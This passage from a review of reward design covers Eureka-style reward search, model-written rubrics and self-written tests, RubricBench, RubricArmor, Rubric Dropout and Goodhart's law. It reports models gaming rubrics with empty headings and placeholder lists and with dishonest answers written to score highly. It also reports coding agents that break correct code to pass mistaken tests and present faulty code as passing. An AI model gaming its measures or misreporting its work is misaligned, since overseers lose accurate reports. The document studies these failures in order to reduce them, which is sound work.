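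Another method trained a separate skill for each move between stages, and its robot completed about six laps. Each skill was rewarded for reaching the next stage as soon as possible, so the robot ran at full speed to the marker, overshot, and had to slow down before turning back, whereas the other robot learned to brake early. Optimising the subtasks separately reduced the number of laps by about a third, even though the stages were correct.

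A reward machine also needs a labelling function, which determines which events are happening at each moment (*Counting Reward Automata*, 2023). In the parcel example, this function only has to compare positions on a map. A reward machine for a help desk could require the agent to solve the problem before closing the ticket, but someone would still have to write the code that detects a solved problem.

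### Eureka

Most designers work by trial and error instead. In a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards this way, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities built, automated the process with OpenAI's GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
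2. The system trains a policy with each one.
3. A fitness function, supplied in advance, scores the policies, and the system selects the reward that produced the best one.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward and its score, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

The researchers tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of 400 reward functions, and compared the results with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other, or 83% of all tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

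Without the record of the reward's parts, the average normalised score on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%, because a single score doesn't show why a reward failed. Eureka also produced rewards that taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, but people split the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow the sequence of positions in a spin. A hand trained on the whole task from the start couldn't complete one cycle.

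Eureka's rewards can be any code that runs, so the shaping theorem guarantees nothing about them. Eureka instead uses the fitness function to reject rewards that teach the robot to do something other than the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. All eight ran without errors, so Eureka needed the fitness score to choose among them.

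People had supplied that score with the benchmark tasks. The system therefore derived a training signal, while the criterion of success came from outside.

Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not fully match what people want, as happened in one of their experiments. They had a person describe in words how a humanoid robot's running should improve, and used those comments to guide the revisions. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred the resulting robot to the one from the original search. It ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and steadier, which the score did not capture.

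### Replacing the supplied score

Some later systems mainly improve the search. *EvoNav* (2026) uses simple rules and small trial policies to screen rewards for robot navigation before running full training. *R²E* (2026) assigns different roles to parallel copies of the language model so that they don't all search in the same way. Other systems have tried to do without the supplied score, which changes how much they must work out themselves.

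In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model write the metric too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and the objective. The model proposes a metric, writes code to calculate it from the robot's movements, and writes more code to rank the candidate rewards. It does this three times, and a vote among the three resulting programs decides which reward to keep.

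LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, with LEARN-Opt using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The final rewards were judged with metrics written by people. The table gives the average of ten runs, with the best run in brackets, for new policies trained under conditions the search had not used.

| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
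| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 (7.82) | 5.30 (8.07) | 7.01 (7.49) |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 (5.90) | 4.46 (5.42) | 4.53 (5.14) |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) | 0.16 (0.54) |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.46 (0.37) |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 (4.52) | 5.59 (3.40) | 6.88 (3.38) |

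LEARN-Opt's best run beat the original reward on four of the five tasks and Eureka's best run on three. The average run of each method was worse than the original reward on all five. Supplying human metrics improved LEARN-Opt's average on every task except balancing the pole, though only slightly on the humanoid and cabinet tasks.

Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and take the best result. But they used the human metrics to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such metrics would need another way to find that run, so the bracketed figures overstate what the system can do alone. The objectives also made the metric easy to choose. Speed is the obvious metric for "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", but an objective like "make our help desk better" doesn't indicate which metric to use.

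*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a Sony AI study unconnected with the Eureka team, used a looser objective. It asked for an agent to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" in a racing video game. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, compared agents two at a time from video and driving data, and the system ranked them by the model's choices instead of a score. One of the researchers then wrote comments on the winner to guide the next round.

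In all ten runs, the final agent kept its collisions and time off the track within limits set by GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent. Three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model, rather than a person, wrote the comments, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits.

The model chose between agents much better than its comments might suggest. Its choices matched people's 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, the model's agreement with people fell to 63%. Picking the better of two drivers may be easier than explaining what is wrong with one. However, the study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models might write better comments.

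*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* makes the broadest comparison so far, running six earlier methods on the same robot tasks with the same training budgets. One of them, RDA, has no access to the benchmark's score and instead uses a vision-language model to rate, from still images, how much of the task the robot completed. RDA performed less consistently on tasks such as bathing a patient in bed, where success is harder to see than in tasks such as pressing a button.

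Most refinements from earlier papers added little. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the policy version that scored highest on its own reward during training. The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA, including showing the judge data on the robot's state as well as images. The result, ERA-U, ranked above every earlier method that uses the benchmark score except REvolve. ERA-S, a version that does use the score to select rewards, ranked first.

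ERA-U is good evidence that a system can select its own training rewards without using the score. People used the score to design ERA-U, by trying 24 configurations on four tasks, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out.

The benchmark score is also an imperfect measure of success. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether the robots had done their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the score on simple manipulation (0.78), but weakly on tasks helping patients (0.36) and on humanoid movement (0.26). Nine trained humanoids earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the problem lay in the reward itself, the researchers wrote programs by hand that earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

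In one of the patient tasks, a robot scored well for scratching an itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from video, so the researchers recommend giving the judging model the measurements that success depends on, such as force or speed, though someone still has to know which measurements those are.

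## How models write tests and rubrics to judge their own work

A simulator can measure how fast a robot ran but not how good a reply to a customer was. To judge work like the reply, developers often have one language model write a rubric for each request and another model, the grader, check the response against it. Anthropic's Outcomes uses a rubric to decide whether an agent should revise its draft, and developers can also use the result of a rubric check as a reward in training. For software, a model can write tests, which a computer then runs.

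### From a request to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a common method in which a language model reads a reference answer for each request and writes 7 to 20 criteria that a grader can check separately. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The reference answer supplies some expert knowledge, whereas many other methods use only the request. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish such rubrics from a constitution, which applies the same fixed list of principles to every request.

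The grader then decides whether each criterion is true of the reply. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions like this:

score = [Σ wₖgₖ (over wanted features) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over unwanted features)] / Σ |wₖ|

The weight wₖ is positive for a feature the reply should have and negative for one it should avoid. The grade gₖ is 1 if the grader finds the feature in the reply and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

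Suppose a customer writes to the help desk that they have lost their phone and can't log in without it. A model might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a way to log in without the phone | 5 | Yes | No |
| Says how long it will take | 3 | No | Yes |
| Addresses the customer by name | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for the customer's password | −3 | No | No |
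| Score | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

In training, the model writes several replies to the same request, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Here it would favour reply A. A blank reply would still score 0.25, because it doesn't ask for a password.

The rubric may be wrong. This one has no penalty for a reply that falsely claims staff have already restored the account. The grader may also misapply a good criterion, for example by giving reply B the 5 points because it talks about logging in. A better grader would stop giving B those points, but it still wouldn't penalise the false claim.

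### Tests that models write for their own code

A computer applies a software test exactly, by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one. This removes most grader errors, so software tests are a fairly clean measure of how well models choose criteria.

Models do poorly at writing tests for their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran each set on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs the same model had written for the same request.

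| Model | Test sets that passed the correct program | Test sets that failed a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

A good set of tests would score near 100% in both of the middle columns. Fable 5's tests were the most likely to accept correct code, but they rejected only about 13% of its wrong code (95% interval 1% to 29%). Fable 5 may also have had a harder task than the other models, since it produced wrong programs in only seven projects and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch.

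*FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents that build a program in stages and rely on their own tests. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed hidden tests. That figure fell to 24.5% when the agent had failed the previous stage. The paper also compared runs of the same stage that ended differently. The code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's test was a very weak predictor of whether the code would pass the hidden tests.

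A model's code and tests can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose a shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, and a model takes this to mean fewer than 30 days. Its code rejects a return on day 30, its test checks for that rejection, and the test passes. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which studied an agent that writes tests and code together, found that in most of the agent's failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. When code and test disagree, the agent has to decide which one is wrong, and it sometimes breaks correct code to satisfy a mistaken test.

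*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this in programs that simulate how solid objects bend and vibrate. Of 249 submissions that failed independent checks, 71 (28.5%) shared an untested assumption or error with the agent's own reference calculations. Other agents tested too narrowly. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program worked there but failed on a distorted shape. The 28.5% covers only failed submissions, so it doesn't measure how often self-testing goes wrong overall.

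A programmer can check the tests by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "<" to a ">", and seeing whether at least one test fails. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent writes both the code and the tests. The method exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it wouldn't expose the mistake about returns. If someone changes "fewer than 30 days" to "30 days or fewer", the model's test fails and so looks sound, even though the changed code is correct.

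False passes may do less harm than these figures suggest. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested one simple agent program and found that in 25% to 34% of the runs where the code passed a test the agent had written, that code failed the hidden tests. Only 2% to 6% later reached a version that passed, so stopping early loses few correct solutions. But the user still receives faulty code with a report that it passed its tests.

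Models can also write very good tests for finding faults in finished programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) collected 596 attempts by several models at programming-contest problems, all of which had passed the published sample tests. An agent running on Claude wrote tests that caught 95.2% of the faulty programs in the comparison, while the best existing test generator caught 80.9%. These figures rank the methods but aren't absolute detection rates, because nobody had a complete official set of tests. Contest problems also specify precisely what a correct program does, so the agent had to guess less than it would with a vague request.

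### RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the criteria for open-ended work. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets that record which response people preferred. For each pair, annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the instruction, without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer combined their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on.

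Language models then judged each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had written, and with the human-written one. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people's preference, where random guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
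| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro gained 3.1 points from writing its own rubric and another 22.1 from switching to the human rubric. Since the judge and the responses stayed the same, the second gain came from the criteria. Stronger models didn't come much closer to the human rubrics than weaker models did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gaps, at 28.3 points each.

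The model-written rubrics often failed to account for requests that were impossible or incomplete. One user asked for Java code to translate SQL database queries into MongoDB's format and "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The model's rubric required the code to cover all cases and added other requirements, such as a particular software library. It therefore favoured a partial converter that falsely claimed to handle everything over a response that admitted its limits and offered working code for some cases. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The model's rubric favoured a response that assumed 3% and marked down one that asked for the rate.

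Using more compute to write rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% as the number of rubrics it drafted for each request rose from 4 to 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. When Gemini-3-Flash revised its own rubric, its accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%, but it reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight.

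Generating more drafts only helps with criteria that the model sometimes produces. A criterion that appears in one draft out of five, on average, will almost certainly appear in at least one of 32. But if the model always assumes that "all cases" can be covered, none of the 32 drafts will include a criterion that checks this assumption, and all of them will add more criteria about libraries and coding style. Revision has a similar limit when the model can see only its own list.

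The human rubrics also expose some of the judge's errors, because the verdict is wrong even though the criteria are good. In one case, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both responses met every criterion, so the judge made up a new criterion to separate them. Errors like these and ambiguity about which response is better each explain part of the remaining disagreements, which are about 15%.

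### How far to trust the gap

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, such as those where the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. They also used judge models to find pairs that led to faulty reasoning. This selection is why several judges did worse than chance, and why 60.4% is not an estimate of how well Gemini-3-Pro would judge ordinary work. It may also have widened the gap, because the researchers selected for cases that models tend to misjudge but didn't select for cases that people tend to misjudge.

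The standard of success is also human preference, which may give human rubrics an advantage. People who write criteria and people who compare responses probably have some tastes in common. I don't think this undermines the result much,

 because the purpose of a rubric is to capture what people want. It does limit what the result means, since annotators who agree with each other may still differ from the particular user who typed the request.

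The study's hallucination rate is a weaker measure because it can count sensible criteria that are simply missing from a short human list of essentials. Zhang and colleagues call a generated criterion a hallucination if it matches nothing in the human rubric, and 54% to 76% of criteria fit that description across five ways of generating rubrics. One method wrote 15.4 criteria per rubric on average, while most human rubrics had four to six. Even if it had matched five human criteria once each, about two-thirds of its list would have counted as hallucinated. The methods also missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, which is better evidence of a problem.

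The models are also out of date. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested 11 newer ones by having each write rubrics for 150 requests like the "all cases" example, where the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't support what the user wants. Opus 5, one of the 11, then wrote answers designed to score well on those rubrics. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one.

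Rubrics written by Opus 5 failed in 8% of cases, compared with 10% to 11% for the three versions of GPT-5.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. In one failure, the user demanded a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents provided reported no prevention trials. The rubric, written by an Anthropic Sonnet model, gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

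Newer models therefore seem to make this mistake less often, though the measured rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 attacks, they found failure rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. These attacks came from an especially hard subset. Rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence supports never failed on that subset.

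Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, found that revising a rubric can help when the revision draws on more than the model's own list of criteria. Their system writes five rubrics, uses each to score example responses from a strong model and a weak one, and keeps the rubric that best separates the two. It then adds criteria for flaws it finds in new test responses and removes criteria that the weak model's responses meet more often than the strong model's. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, the correlation between their rankings of responses and the rankings from expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.428 after two rounds, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method relies on the stronger model's responses being better, and the researchers still recommend that experts review every rubric.

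They also ran six methods on RubricBench. The best reached 59.8%, but only on pairs whose scores clearly differed, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Gemini-3-Pro's 60.4%.

Models trained to write rubrics have had mixed results. *GenRubric* (2026) compared several of them with expert rubrics on 700 requests, and RubricARROW-8B had a rank correlation of only 0.22. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a general model, Qwen3-14B, missed much of the clinical detail in physicians' rubrics, and that showing it rubrics for similar questions helped modestly. None of these methods closely reproduced the experts' judgements.

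### RubricArmor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for bad answers that a rubric would accept. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer saying that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, searches for such answers and repairs the rubric in a loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
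2. A grader checks that it gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survived.

The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader throughout. The table gives the average accuracy in picking the better response.

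| How Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly from the request | 70.11% |
| Described possible defects without writing a bad answer | 71.69% |
| Wrote answers that satisfied the rubric, without aiming for defects | 72.80% |
| Used ChasingTail, the best earlier method | 73.97% |
| Used the full RubricArmor loop | 77.09% |

Writing an answer that had a defect was much more useful than describing the defect in the abstract, because the system could then check whether the rubric missed it. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

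Three models trained to write rubrics scored between 63.93% and 68.46%, below the direct method, although one had the best result on a set of difficult chat questions. The models were small, with 8 billion parameters, so their low scores don't show that training can't work.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three models with the rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a test that corrects for length, it raised the win rate of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 15.62% to 24.34%, while ChasingTail reached 22.84%. Another language model judged these contests.

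All the agents in the loop ran on one model, so they could share its blind spots, as could the writer and grader in Outcomes. The loop is better suited to omissions that the model can recognise when shown an example. The researchers did not test the loop on RubricBench, so its effect on the gap with human rubrics there is unknown.

### Training a model on a rubric

A rubric that works well for comparing ordinary answers may stop working once a model is trained to score highly on it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics and measured grader errors and rubric errors separately.

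To measure grader errors, the researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models regraded the answers with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

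Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic.

To check for rubric errors, the researchers asked the panel to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. Even when the model had been trained with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

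The rubrics did little to discourage these losses. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that a statement was true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational and that they haven't tested whether different weights would fix the problem.

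The judges without a rubric are also models, and such judges did badly on RubricBench. But in the hard pairs there, a bias towards longer responses could often mislead judges, whereas here the panel preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain this result. A strong grader reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but didn't eliminate it.

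### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar decline throughout training. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to a separate set of questions. Developers rarely use a model like Sonnet to grade every answer in training because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

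On hard medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the scores given by Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If one grader had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved in parallel. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information.

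To address this, the researchers leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a question, so the scores stay comparable. A tidy list of headings then earns a reward only on steps that include the criterion about structure, while a good answer scores well on most selections of criteria. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model they trained, which has 8 billion parameters.

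| Criteria left out in training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method barely changed the peak in medicine and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, Sonnet's score still fell by 16 to 18 points. Stopping at the peak would have been better than any of these runs, but a developer needs the expensive grader to identify it.

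Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Leaving out similar criteria as a group raises this to one in two, and it improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects. Neither version can add a missing criterion, so if nothing in the rubric penalises false statements, training on half of it won't either.

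### Models that write the rubric they must satisfy

In Yu, Xu and colleagues' *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric before each answer, and part of its reward comes from meeting that rubric. This gives it an incentive to write criteria that are trivially easy to meet. Its reward is

0.3 × (score on a reference rubric) + 0.5 × (score on its own rubric) + 0.2 × (format score)

The reference rubric comes from an existing dataset. The format score is highest when the model writes ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen, so the model can't get the full score by writing a single easy criterion.

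The model could still write ten easy criteria. If its answer meets all ten but only 60% of the reference rubric, its reward is 0.18 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.88. If it writes ten demanding criteria and its answer meets 80% of both rubrics, its reward is 0.24 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.84, which is lower even though the answer is better.

Yu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different parts of this reward. They tested how well each version followed instructions and how well its rubrics helped another model judge other responses.

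| Rubric used for the reward | Following instructions | Judging with its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Reference only | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Its own only | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63 |

Guided only by its own rubric, the model got better at following instructions, while its rubrics became a worse measure of other responses. It had learned to meet its own criteria more consistently, which is useful even when the criteria are imperfect. But anyone who judged its progress by its score on its own rubrics would have missed this decline. Shan and Shao warn of this kind of feedback loop in systems that update the model and its criteria together.

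The researchers also removed the part of the format score that depends on the number of criteria. On open-ended tasks, the average rubric shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and the share of independent expert criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. The model had merged several requirements into each broad criterion rather than keeping only easy ones. For a request to describe an artwork, it wrote two criteria and its answer met 27% of the expert criteria, compared with 13 criteria and 81% when the number of criteria affected the reward. The best results came after about 90 training steps, whereas the decline in Rubric Dropout's medical runs began around step 240, so the model may not have trained long enough to learn that easy criteria raise its reward.

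## Why optimising a chosen measure can defeat the objective

A model trained on a rubric can keep scoring higher after its answers have started to get worse. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in data is liable to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is the original form of Goodhart's law. Several faults can cause the collapse, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

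### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. Suppose the help-desk agent tries twenty reply templates for a week each and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction score. The winner is probably a good template, but it probably also had an easy week, so its score will tend to fall afterwards.

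In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has checked that it tracks the objective. Among human staff, shorter waits might correlate with better service when waits are between twenty minutes and six hours. An agent that replies within a second, before looking up the customer's account, is far outside that range.

Causal Goodhart happens when an agent raises the measure without doing what used to raise it. Staff closed tickets because they had solved the problem, but the agent can close them without solving anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be good and long, a learned reward may favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

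Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. If the company pays a contractor for each closed ticket, the contractor can split one complaint into three tickets, or file tickets itself and close them. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is fair, because luck makes a relationship look stronger than it is but doesn't make it collapse. The distinction is still useful in practice, because running each template for longer reduces the role of luck, whereas more data on closures won't reveal that the agent closes tickets without reading them.

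### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose a template's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. If the true values have variance s² and the noise has variance e², the expected true value of a template with score m is

m × s² / (s² + e²)

When the variance of the noise equals the variance in true quality between templates, the expected true advantage is half the measured one, so a template that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better. If each template handles only a third as many tickets, the variance of the noise triples, the fraction falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 3), and the same 10-point lead corresponds to an average true advantage of only 2.5 points.

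Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much choosing the best-scoring option can exaggerate its advantage. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and compared the best-scoring version with the average of the four. With scores based on 16 test questions, the winner's true lead over that average was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

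This kind of luck makes results disappointing, but it doesn't make selection harmful, because the template with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the score. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

The conclusion depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model with different kinds of error. Normal errors produced a very weak Goodhart effect. But when the errors followed a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, higher scores among the top scorers went with lower true values.

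Rare measurement errors can determine which option an agent selects. Suppose the true values of templates have a standard deviation of 1, and a survey measures them perfectly, except that one template in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score. The agent keeps the template with the highest score.

| Templates tried | Winner's average true value, no bug | Winner's average true value, with the bug | Chance that the winner has the bug |
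|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | Over 99.9% |

Trying 100 templates is clearly better than trying ten, but trying 10,000 is no better than trying ten, because about ten of the 10,000 have the bug and the agent ends up choosing among those. Meanwhile, the winning score climbs past 20, so the agent's own records show excellent progress.

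### When it is safe to exchange one reward for another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can replace the true reward with a proxy and be certain that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Each point gained on the proxy adds a point of true value, and the robot can lose at most one point in exchange, by not cleaning the kitchen.

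This proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the robot's current state and action.

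The proof is short if policies may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose rewards A and B never disagree, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two, and varying the weight gives every value in between. Suppose some other policy has the same value under A as a coin that picks the best policy 30% of the time, but the same value under B as a 50% coin. A 40% coin then beats that policy under A and loses to it under B, which contradicts the assumption that A and B never disagree. Every policy must therefore have the same value as the same coin under both rewards, so A and B rank all policies identically.

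The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered. Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies avoids it, because a safe and different proxy then nearly always exists, although knowing that it exists doesn't help a designer find it. One condition in the finite-list part of the work fails in a special case where the policies' average behaviour varies along only one line, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it.

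The definition is also very strict, because it counts disagreements that are too small to matter and ones that optimisation would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a more practical definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a trusted reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Ticket closures are hackable by this standard too, because closing every ticket unread would maximise them but do much worse than the staff did.

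### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

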